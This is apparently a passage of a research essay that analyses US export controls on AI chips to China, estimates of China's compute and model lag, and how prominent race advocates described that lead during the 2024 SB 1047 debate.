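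The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, acknowledged the problem a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the second rule, states that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The bureau had rejected a long notice period for the first rule because Chinese buyers could have used it to stockpile equipment and components. The buyers still had about a year to stockpile A800 and H800 chips.

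### The 2023 limits and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed and kept the limit of 4,800, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. It also added a second measure:

**performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

Without it, a Chinese company could have bought a larger number of small chips that together were as powerful as the banned ones. For chips meant for data centres, the limits worked as follows:

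| Total processing performance | Performance density | What a seller to China needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | to notify the government, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | to notify the government, which had 25 days to object |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside all four rows. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance was therefore 2,368, or 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. If the H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, its density was 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. At the same performance, a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded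 that limit. Nvidia met the rule with a very large chip that used only 78 of its 144 processing units.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | under 600 | legal | restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | under 600 | legal | restricted |
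| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | legal | legal |

Within weeks of the new rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the H20 as "perfectly straddling the line" and reported that it ran language models more than 20% faster than the H100, despite having only 15% of the H100's calculating speed. Memory speed matters most for generating text, and the H20 could read 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.3 for the H100. The 2023 rule therefore made it much harder for Chinese companies to train large models, but did little to stop them from running models they already had.

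The new rule also covered more countries, as well as Chinese companies operating outside China. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres abroad. Chinese companies could still rent access to restricted chips. In June 2024 Triolo and Schaefer wrote that a Chinese company could use an A100 or H100 through an American cloud service, and that the Commerce Department had only drafted a proposal to make those services report such customers.

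### The rules of December 2024

The third set of rules was mainly meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. It restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

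It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data. According to WorldECR (2024), the limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so a 100-square-millimetre stack would exceed it if it ran faster than 200 gigabytes per second.

One stated aim of the controls was to slow China's development of advanced AI. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of them, said the earlier controls had already "hindered" China's production of advanced chips and AI, but the announcement included no measurement of this. The December rules came too late to affect the Chinese models released in 2024, and Nvidia's H20 chip could still be legally sold to China.

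### How many chips China had

Chinese companies had bought many chips before each rule took effect. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The AI company SenseTime claimed to have 45,000 GPUs in 2024. Triolo and Schaefer thought that Chinese developers had enough chips, counting Chinese ones, to train most models, particularly smaller ones, for another 12 to 18 months. They thought the largest companies had enough for several years.

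By late 2024 outsiders thought DeepSeek had far more chips than its original 10,000 A100s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had at least 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. ChinaTalk described this as "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the A100s. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues gave a breakdown of about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which would leave roughly 30,000 H20s. On these figures, the 50,000 chips together were as fast as about 24,500 H100s. That is eight times the computing power of the original A100s, which is less than one order of magnitude. Nvidia could not legally sell the H100 to China, so if the estimate is right, DeepSeek had either evaded the rules or used chips in another country.

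The most useful estimates for China as a whole come from a July 2025 Epoch AI article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), which looked back at the chip supply in 2024. The last column of the table converts its estimates into the equivalent number of H100s, based on computing speed.

| Chips reaching Chinese users in 2024 | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
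|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold legally | about 1 million | about 150,000, if all were H20s |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 200,000 | about 76,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | tens of thousands | tens of thousands, if most were H100s |

Blablová and Rahman write that most of the legally sold chips were H800s and H20s. But the H800 was illegal to sell to China by 2024, so nearly all legal deliveries that year should have been H20s or weaker chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in the nine months to January 2025.

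These figures show strong demand for the H20, contradicting Triolo and Schaefer's June 2024 report that major Chinese companies were losing interest in it because it was so weak compared with Huawei's chips. The estimates also suggest that smuggling mattered more than the number of smuggled chips implies, because an H100 could calculate nearly seven times as fast as an H20.

Even so, a million H20s had only about one and a half times the total computing speed of 100,000 H100s, and Lee said each of his American competitors used 100,000 chips. Dozens of Chinese companies had to share those H20s, and they used many of them to run models instead of training new ones.

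Rental prices for computing power also suggested a shortage. Triolo and Schaefer cite an estimate that the contract price Chinese start-ups paid had risen by 50% since the summer of 2023. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI said the price changed every day for a long period. Seventeen city governments promised start-ups vouchers for computing time, worth up to about $300,000. The export controls may have caused this shortage, but so may the many companies that had started training models at the same time.

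### Huawei's chips and who made them

If China could make good AI chips itself, the controls would matter less. The leading candidate in 2024 was Huawei's Ascend 910B. It does 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little more than the A100 and 38% of what the H100 does. Patel, Nishball and Xie had also placed it between the two. Triolo and Schaefer warned that it could perform worse in real work than its specifications suggested.

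Many Chinese companies used Huawei chips to run models and saved their Nvidia chips for training, partly because of Huawei's software. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often described its programming tools as unstable and badly documented. In January 2024 iFlytek presented Spark 3.5, reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. But of the 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data on notable Chinese models, more than 90% had used Western chips.

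Huawei also could not make enough chips. Triolo and Schaefer reported demand for more than a million, five times the number Huawei reportedly made that year. They blamed its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, which was having trouble with its 7-nanometre process. That process was several years behind the best in the world. Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half the chips SMIC made with it worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer.

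It later emerged that SMIC had probably not made all of Huawei's chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, says that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) from TSMC, in violation of the controls. Blablová and Rahman report that some of the dies, officially made for the Chinese company Sophgo, matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B chip. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo but maintained that it had followed the rules.

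Huawei's output in 2024 was therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could do. Those who, like Aschenbrenner, took it as a sign that China could supply itself overestimated those factories. Two million dies were enough for ten times as many 910Bs as Huawei reportedly made that year, so something other than dies was probably also in short supply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck by September 2025, which suggests that the December 2024 restriction on it was well chosen.

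### What Liang Wenfeng said about chips

The best-known Chinese statement about the controls came from Liang Wenfeng, in the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. Asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek was then publicly known to have 10,000 A100s, and the interviewer said it was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with that many.

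DeepSeek could have 10,000 A100s and still be short of chips, because they were plenty for training a model like DeepSeek-V2 but not a much larger one. By a rough calculation, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they could do the arithmetic for training V2 in about 12 days. A training run the size of GPT-4's, using Epoch AI's estimate of its compute, would have kept all of them busy for about six and a half months.

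Liang also said in the interview that DeepSeek had cut its prices because research on new designs had lowered its costs. He said the company neither subsidised its prices nor tried to make large profits. V2's very low price is compatible with a shortage of chips for training, because running the model took few chips.

Liang attributed only part of China's lag to the controls. He estimated a fourfold disadvantage in compute, which he traced to weaker methods and data rather than a lack of chips. He said the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, not the "one or two years" people often cited. He thought Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people.

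If Liang's estimate was right, the effects of having less compute and using it less efficiently multiplied. A Chinese company with a quarter of an American competitor's compute, and methods a quarter as efficient, could do only as much as the American company could with a sixteenth of its compute.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a two-year gap

In January 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate of how far Chinese developers lagged in training compute. It divided the models in its database into those with at least one Chinese developer and all others. From each group it took the models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, then kept only language models and models that combine language with images or other media. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

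Epoch AI then fitted a trend line to each group, allowing the growth rate to change at most once. The training compute of the Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since October 2021, compared with 4.8-fold a year for the others. At 2.9-fold a year, China would need about two years to reach the level the others had already reached.

A slightly different rule for choosing the trend line gave a Chinese growth rate of 3.5-fold a year and a gap of about a year and a half. Epoch AI also had to guess the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores, though it found that leaving them out made little difference. It may also have missed some Chinese models.

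Two years of 2.9-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 2.9 × 2.9 ≈ 8.4, so the non-Chinese trend was about 8.4 times as high as the Chinese one. Projecting both trends backwards at their growth rates gives a ratio of only about 1.6 in October 2021. That fits the data on individual models, since Inspur's Yuan 1.0 used slightly more compute in 2021 than GPT-3 had a year earlier.

China therefore started to fall behind in compute about a year before the first export controls in October 2022. Epoch AI's alternative calculation puts the change even earlier, in April 2021. The controls cannot have started the divergence, though they may have made it worse later. Epoch AI's trend line could not show a second slowdown after the controls because it allowed only one change in the growth rate.

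### Why the lag in ability was shorter

A two-year gap in compute can be consistent with Lee's estimate that the best Chinese models were only six to nine months behind, because his estimate is of model capability.

The two years are the time China would need to reach the current non-Chinese level if its compute kept growing at its slower rate. The lag, as defined earlier, is how long ago the leaders were at China's current level. It was shorter, about 16 months, because the leaders' compute grew faster, at 4.8-fold a year.

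Better methods shorten the lag in ability further. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that developers need about four times less compute each year to reach the same ability. A Chinese company that trains a model a year after an American one can use what everybody has learned in the meantime, so it can match the older model with a quarter of the compute. If everyone has the same methods, the leaders' compute and methods together improve by 4.8 × 4 = 19.2 times a year. The lag is then the time they need to improve 8.4-fold:

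**log 8.4 ÷ log 19.2 ≈ 0.72 years, or about 9 months**

| Way of counting | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Time China needs to reach the current non-Chinese level of compute | 24 |
| Time since the others had China's current level of compute | 16 |
| The same, with methods improving fourfold a year for everyone | 9 |
| The same, with Chinese methods four times less efficient | 14 |

The last row uses Liang's estimate. Its result matches the 14 months that China took to pass GPT-4, but the inputs are too rough to conclude much from the match. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought methods could improve as much as tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods and the same shortage of compute would be only about seven months behind.

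A follower could also shorten the lag by skipping some of the experiments that failed for the leader, because it already knows what worked. Estimates of training compute, like the figure DeepSeek later published for V3, leave out failed experiments and count only the final training run. An unusually efficient developer could also shorten the lag by doing better than Epoch AI's trend, which describes the ten largest models in each group.

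A short lag in ability therefore did not prove that Chinese companies had enough chips. It also did not mean they could keep up, because the 8.4-fold gap was growing by about 65% a year.

### Whether the controls were working

The success of Chinese models led some people to conclude that the controls were failing. Fortune (2026) still describes DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025 as proof that Chinese companies could compete with the best of Silicon Valley despite the restrictions. But according to the Institute for Progress, the vast majority of the chips DeepSeek used for its models that winter were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold legally. DeepSeek's success shows that the limits had let useful chips through, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if the first rule had also covered the H800.

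Others thought the controls were working, but with a delay. Patel and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's large stock of chips to the time the rules took to catch up with Nvidia's products. A company can use its chips for years, so a ban on new sales mainly affects it when it wants to train a model too large for the chips it already has. Triolo and Schaefer's estimate implied that some developers might reach that point in the second half of 2025. If the delay was that long, the good Chinese models of 2024 were not evidence for or against the 2023 rule.

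Some people also thought the controls were making Chinese companies more efficient. Triolo and Schaefer expected a lack of chips to push them towards smaller but capable models. Liang partly supported this when he said that DeepSeek studied new designs to get more ability out of "limited resources". But V2's workaround for the H800's slow links mostly offset a handicap the controls had created, and Liang traced latent attention to a researcher's idea, not to the shortage.

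DeepSeek was also unlike most Chinese companies. ChinaTalk points out that it was under no pressure to earn money and had probably run its own data centre since 2019. If a shortage of chips were enough to make a company inventive, the many Chinese companies with fewer chips than DeepSeek would probably have produced more designs like V2.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

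- If the controls were failing, Chinese companies would pay about as much for computing power as companies elsewhere, and their training compute would grow about as fast.
- If they were working with a delay, the gap in compute would widen most after 2024, and companies with large stocks of chips would hold up better than those without.
- If they were making Chinese companies more efficient, new Chinese models would need less compute than American models of the same age and ability, and the difference would have grown since 2022.

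The evidence from 2024 fits the first prediction worst, because rental prices were rising and Chinese training compute was growing more slowly. But a lack of money could also explain the slower growth. Private investment in AI was about twelve times as high in the United States as in China, and Triolo and Schaefer found that many Chinese developers were short of both funding and chips. Liang's statement that money was not the problem rules out this explanation for at least one company.

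The evidence on efficiency was mixed. V2 had needed much less compute than Llama 3 70B, but Liang still thought the best foreign developers were more efficient.

Later work has mostly supported the view that chips were a real constraint. Blablová and Rahman concluded in 2025 that China would probably stay at least one generation behind in hardware and at a substantial disadvantage in training the largest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

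Liang seems to have come to put more weight on chips. In leaked minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting, he says that all the differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He also says in the minutes that DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. DeepSeek had not confirmed that the minutes were genuine when Yicai Global published its report.

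Changes in American policy have made the prediction about a delay hard to test. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and Nvidia said in July that it would get licences to resume them. In 2026 the government began to allow limited H200 sales, case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, so the 2023 limits were no longer fully in force by the time many of the old stocks would have run out.

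## What advocates of a race with China claimed in the summer of 2024

Several of the best-known race advocates published their views on China between early June and early August 2024. By then 01.AI had launched Yi-Large, and DeepSeek had released V2 and set off a price war. From 7 June, anyone could also download Qwen2-72B. There was fairly good public evidence about Chinese models, but most of the advocates used little of it, and few said how far behind China was.

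### Aschenbrenner's view of Chinese models

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest account in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published on 4 June. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon afterwards. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology had been against Iraq in 1991.

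Aschenbrenner thought the United States was "well ahead" for the time being. He wrote that Chinese companies were clearly able to train large models, but that the results were at best comparable to those of America's second tier of laboratories. He gave four pieces of evidence:

- Yi-Large seemed to be about as good as GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena, but it came out more than a year later.
- Yi-34B had essentially the architecture of Llama 2.
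- Qwen's code on Hugging Face often credited the AI company Mistral.
- Worry about China's dependence on American open models had reached the Chinese premier.

His strongest point, which he put in a footnote, is about Yi-Large. That model came out 14 months after GPT-4, the same lag that Epoch AI later measured at that level. The other three points are weaker. Yi-34B's architecture is little evidence of what 01.AI could do, and the source of the warning to the premier is uncertain. Mistral is French, so borrowing from it does not show dependence on America.

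Aschenbrenner also wrote that China did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years. Latent attention, which DeepSeek had published four weeks earlier, was the best available counterexample, even if it was not a key breakthrough. His chapter on China does not mention the company.

### How he expected China to catch up

Aschenbrenner saw all this as only the beginning. He expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI would mean, and thought it could then "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

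He began with chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as Nvidia's A100. An H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. The cost of one A100's worth of computing was therefore:

**Huawei: $17,000 ÷ 1 = $17,000**

**Nvidia: $20,000 to $25,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $6,700 to $8,300**

Huawei's chips thus cost two to two and a half times as much for the same performance, which Aschenbrenner rounded to two to three times. The ratio is slightly lower when calculated from the chips' official computing speeds, at about 1.8 to 2.2.

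He thought China could afford this. By his figures, making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the selling price, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing costs tripled and nothing else changed, the chip would cost up to 40% more and the data centre up to 24% more.

The weakness of this argument is that China's main problem was the number of chips it could make, not their price. Aschenbrenner called the number a "critical open question", but thought China had a very reasonable chance of mass-producing the chips within a few years. SMIC's production problems and Huawei's use of dies from Taiwan make that look optimistic. He was more perceptive about memory. In a footnote he wondered why the United States still allowed China to buy Western high-bandwidth memory, and six months later the Commerce Department restricted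 it.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to matter more than chips for the largest data centres. He thought a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had hardly changed. China's advantage in electricity was real but could not help it much in 2024, because one gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 H100s along with their cooling and other equipment, and all the AI chips that reached Chinese users that year had the combined computing speed of fewer than half that many H100s.

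The other half of the plan was to steal American methods and models. Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better methods, and expected that within a few years Western laboratories' methods would give them the same advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. If compute and methods together improve 19.2-fold a year, the rate estimated in the previous section, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about nine months and a hundredfold advantage is a lead of about 19 months. But he thought American laboratories were so poorly secured that China could easily steal the methods, or even a finished model.

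Aschenbrenner rejected the objection that stolen methods are useless without practical experience. He argued that Chinese companies had already shown they could manage large training runs, and that someone could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call. In his argument, the Chinese models he had described as second-rate were also evidence that China could make good use of what it stole.

### A lead to spend on safety

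Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead because he thought developers might have to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control a superhuman system. With a lead of two years they could do this, but with a lead of two months they would have "no margin at all for safety". He did not think an arms-control treaty between close rivals would hold, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. He wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

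He called for much stricter security at the laboratories, warning that they might otherwise leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also wanted companies to build their computing clusters in the United States instead of in dictatorships, and to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Critics mostly attacked Aschenbrenner's timetable. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that governments could justify almost anything if they believed that a struggle for survival would be decided within three years. With another decade, they would have time for safety research and building trust between countries. His doubts about the timetable rested partly on the claim that language models could not reason, which looked weaker after OpenAI released o1 that September. Kannegieter did not dispute what Aschenbrenner had written about Chinese models,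 but he pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same ideas. According to Transformer, the fund later invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Another objection is that the Chinese government may not have been in the race that Aschenbrenner described. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan, published after his essay, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, who wrote only that the government would mobilise "if and when" it woke up to AGI and gave no date.

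### Altman and Zuckerberg in July

On 25 July the *Washington Post* published an article by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he wrote that the United States led in AI, but that its continued leadership was "far from guaranteed". He gave no figure, but offered as evidence that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up, that Vladimir Putin had said the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030.

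None of these claims described what Chinese models could do. The 2030 target was a goal set in a 2017 government plan, before GPT-3 existed. Altman had been making a similar case for just as long. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

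Altman asked for better security for model weights and training data, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and international institutions for AI. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* reports that he also wanted state governments to do more about power, water and manufacturing. OpenAI needed data centres and electricity whatever China did, but he may still have been right about the country's needs.

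On 23 July, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter arguing that American companies should share their models. Closing them would not keep them from China, he wrote, because its spies could steal them anyway. The next day he told Bloomberg that locking everything down was "really wrong", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology* (2024). He thought it unrealistic to aim to stay five or ten years ahead of China, and proposed "a perpetual, like six-month or eight-month lead".

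Zuckerberg's six to eight months is the clearest number any of the advocates gave that summer, but it is a goal, not an estimate of the lead at the time. He thought a lead of that length, if it lasted, would be "a very big advantage". The six-month safety pause in Aschenbrenner's plan would use up all or most of it.

Zuckerberg's open-weight policy also limits how long the lead can be in practice. A Chinese company could download Llama 3.1 405B on the same day as an American one, and by August 2024 the best open-weight model was almost level with the best closed one on the Chatbot Arena. This did not directly shorten the lag, which counts only models that Chinese companies train themselves, but any Chinese company willing to use an American model was hardly behind at all. Zuckerberg still makes the case for open American models. In August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay and criticised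 American restrictions for helping foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

### Alexandr Wang's two answers

Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers and has large contracts with the US military. He gave two interviews in June that seem hard to reconcile.

In the first, on 12 June, the podcast host asked whether China was really two years behind. According to a summary of 20VC's *Scale's Alex Wang on Why Data Not Compute is the Bottleneck* (2024), Wang said no. He thought China was roughly level, and gave Yi-Large as an example. He was also impressed by how China had expanded its solar and electric car industries, and thought looser rules on data could let it race ahead in AI.

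Less than two weeks later, in ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, Wang said that the best Chinese models were "basically carbon copies of American models", so American leadership was the default outcome. He also expected Chinese models to improve much less than American ones when their developers doubled the compute. The host, Jordan Schneider, had said that Chinese models were basically as good as American ones on SuperCLUE and the Chatbot Arena. Wang replied that he and Schneider were "of one mind", though he may have been agreeing only that the government should study Chinese AI more closely.

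The two answers are compatible if the first was about a gap in scores and the second about a lag in time. A copy can score almost as well as the original and still come out a year later. But listeners could easily have drawn opposite conclusions about how worried to be.

Unlike most advocates, Wang named things that outsiders could measure. He said that Huawei was making about 100,000 AI chips a quarter and Nvidia about a million, and that the United States should worry once Nvidia's lead fell to three to one. Huawei's output was probably about half what he said. The ratio also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, so it measures China's self-sufficiency more than its computing power.

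Like Aschenbrenner, Wang wanted large investments in chips and electricity and much stricter security. He mentioned a Google engineer arrested for taking chip designs and code. Wang said the engineer only had to paste the code into Apple's Notes app and export it as a PDF. He also wanted a national programme in which scientists would contribute their expertise as training data, which was close to what his own company sold.

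### The campaign against California's SB 1047

The China argument was used most immediately against SB 1047, an AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in California. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill", according to Fortune (2024). Opponents told the magazine that the wording was vague, that developers would fear being held responsible for what customers did, and that China could take the lead.

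The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, led the opposition to SB 1047. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's highly critical account of the campaign, reports that besides funding the website that warned about China, the firm hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. On 19 June Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called the bill "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, arguing that America's adversaries were not slowing down. He did not mention any Chinese model.

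In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the more specific claim that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", and argued that this made it the worst time for new burdens. Its only evidence was a *New York Times* article of 25 July, *China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States*. Cade Metz had co-written both that article and the February article that described Chinese companies as almost entirely dependent on American systems. The firm could have cited Qwen2-72B's test results, which were public and would have made a stronger case.

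The letter also warned that developers might leave California for other states and countries, "including China". Few would have moved to China to escape regulation, since companies there already needed government approval before making a language model public.

How much the bill would have helped China depends on how many American models it covered and how much it would have slowed their development. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that at least three existing models exceeded a threshold in the bill, but it used the wrong threshold. Its figure, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, applied to compute spent adapting a model the bill already covered. The threshold for a new model was 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about a fifth of that, and Qwen2-72B used about 3%.

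The firm was right that the bill would soon have covered the leading American models. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would get from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. But the firm did not estimate how many months developers would lose. They might have done some of the required work anyway, since OpenAI had already spent seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 without any such law.

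The campaign succeeded when Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, describes Casado, a partner at the firm, as one of the bill's most forceful opponents. There is no way to tell how much the China argument contributed, because the campaign also relied heavily on arguments about the bill's likely effects on start-ups and open-weight models.

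### Andreessen and Amodei

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, does not seem to have put a number on the American lead in 2024. He came closest in early March, when he argued online with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company for publishing less of its research. Andreessen suggested that Chinese spies would find OpenAI an easy target and wrote that it "must be immediately nationalized", according to Fortune (2024). He was probably mocking Khosla's position, since his own firm opposed much milder government intervention. If he did believe that China could take whatever OpenAI developed, then in his view the American lead was already close to zero.

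Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave no figure either. His main statement of the year, the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, came out in October. According to Transformer's summary of his "entente strategy", a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face the group's superior AI-equipped armed forces. Aschenbrenner asked for less in his proposed deal, since he was willing to promise China that nobody would interfere in its internal affairs.

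### Who said "close" and who said "years"

The table includes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose estimate from the previous December was still the best-known official one.

| Advocate | Date | What they said about the lead | Category | Main policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | December 2023 | "A couple years" | Years | Export controls |
| Marc Andreessen | March 2024 | Nothing specific | No figure | Less regulation |
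| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 4 June | "Well ahead"; GPT-4's level reached over a year later | About a year, at GPT-4's level | Security, power and computing clusters |
| Alexandr Wang, 20VC | 12 June | Neck-and-neck, not two years | Close | Looser rules on data |
| Anjney Midha | 19 June | Nothing specific | No figure | Reject SB 1047 |
| Alexandr Wang, ChinaTalk | 25 June | Chinese models are copies; the US leads by default | No figure | Security, chips, power and data |
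| Mark Zuckerberg | 24 July | Six to eight months, as a goal | No estimate of the present lead | Open-weight models |
| Sam Altman | 25 July | A lead, "far from guaranteed" | No figure | Security, data centres and power |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | China is "rapidly catching up" | Close, but no figure | Reject SB 1047 |
| Dario Amodei | October | Nothing specific | No figure | Chip controls and an alliance of democracies |

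None of the private advocates claimed a current lead of several years. Those who had estimated the gap at two years or more that spring, such as Joe Tsai of Alibaba and the investor Jenny Xiao, were not calling for a race. This is roughly what one would expect, because a very long lead makes a race seem less urgent. Raimondo was the exception, but she was defending a policy already in force and had reason to say it was working.

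### The Chinese evidence the advocates used

Yi-Large was the only recent Chinese model that any of the advocates cited. Aschenbrenner took it as evidence that China was over a year behind, while Wang took it as evidence that China had caught up. The same result supports both readings, because Aschenbrenner was looking at the time lag and Wang probably at the gap in scores. Kai-Fu Lee, whose company made the model, was less optimistic than Wang. In May, he had said that when GPT-5 came, "we will be steps behind", according to Fortune (2024).

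The advocates hardly mentioned DeepSeek-V2, although it was relevant to several of their arguments. Midha argued that a fixed compute threshold would soon be outdated because developers kept finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. He could have cited V2, which had just matched Llama 3 70B on non-Chinese tasks with a fifth of the compute. V2 was also evidence against Wang's description of the best Chinese models as carbon copies.

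The advocates also said little about how Chinese developers saw their own position. In an interview published in China in July, Liang Wenfeng said that the chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem. Altman could have quoted this in support of export controls, and it would have been better evidence than the remark by Putin that he quoted.

One likely reason for these gaps is that the advocates could persuade people without evidence from China. Andreessen said in July 2023 that conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington went very differently depending on whether China came up, according to Mollman (2023). Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described this more critically to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

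### An argument that works for any lead

Someone can argue that the United States must protect its lead whether they believe the lead is large or small enough to disappear soon. Learning its true size would therefore not change the recommendation.

The size of the lead does not always matter. A laboratory that can prevent the theft of its models at a reasonable cost should do so whether it is two months ahead or two years, and several of the advocates' security proposals are of this kind. But the size does matter when a policy trades some of the lead for something else, as SB 1047 would have done.

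Suppose, for example, that a law permanently slows American progress by 10%, while Chinese developers keep moving at the old American speed. The lead then shrinks by 10% of the time that passes:

**time until China catches up = lead ÷ slowdown**

| Lead at the start | 5% slowdown | 10% slowdown | 25% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 8 months |
| 9 months | 15 years | 7.5 years | 3 years |
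| 24 months | 40 years | 20 years | 8 years |

Even a mild law could put a two-month lead over China at risk. If the lead were two years, the United States could accept the same law for a long time and change it if China started to get close. The risk would be smaller still if, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had argued, Chinese developers relied on American advances and would slow down too. Opponents of SB 1047 who said it would let China take the lead therefore needed at least rough estimates of the lead and of the slowdown the law would cause, but they published neither.

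The advocates' best reply is that policy should depend on how the lead is changing. Aschenbrenner compared dismissing China in 2024 to dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Google looked far behind because it had not yet made a serious effort, but a year and a half later it was a strong competitor. Wang said that the United States had let China catch up in hypersonic missiles and some space technology before responding, and feared it would do the same with AI. The reply is especially strong for electricity. Aschenbrenner complained that American power projects could spend a decade in reviews and permitting, so a government that waited until the lead was gone would be far too late.

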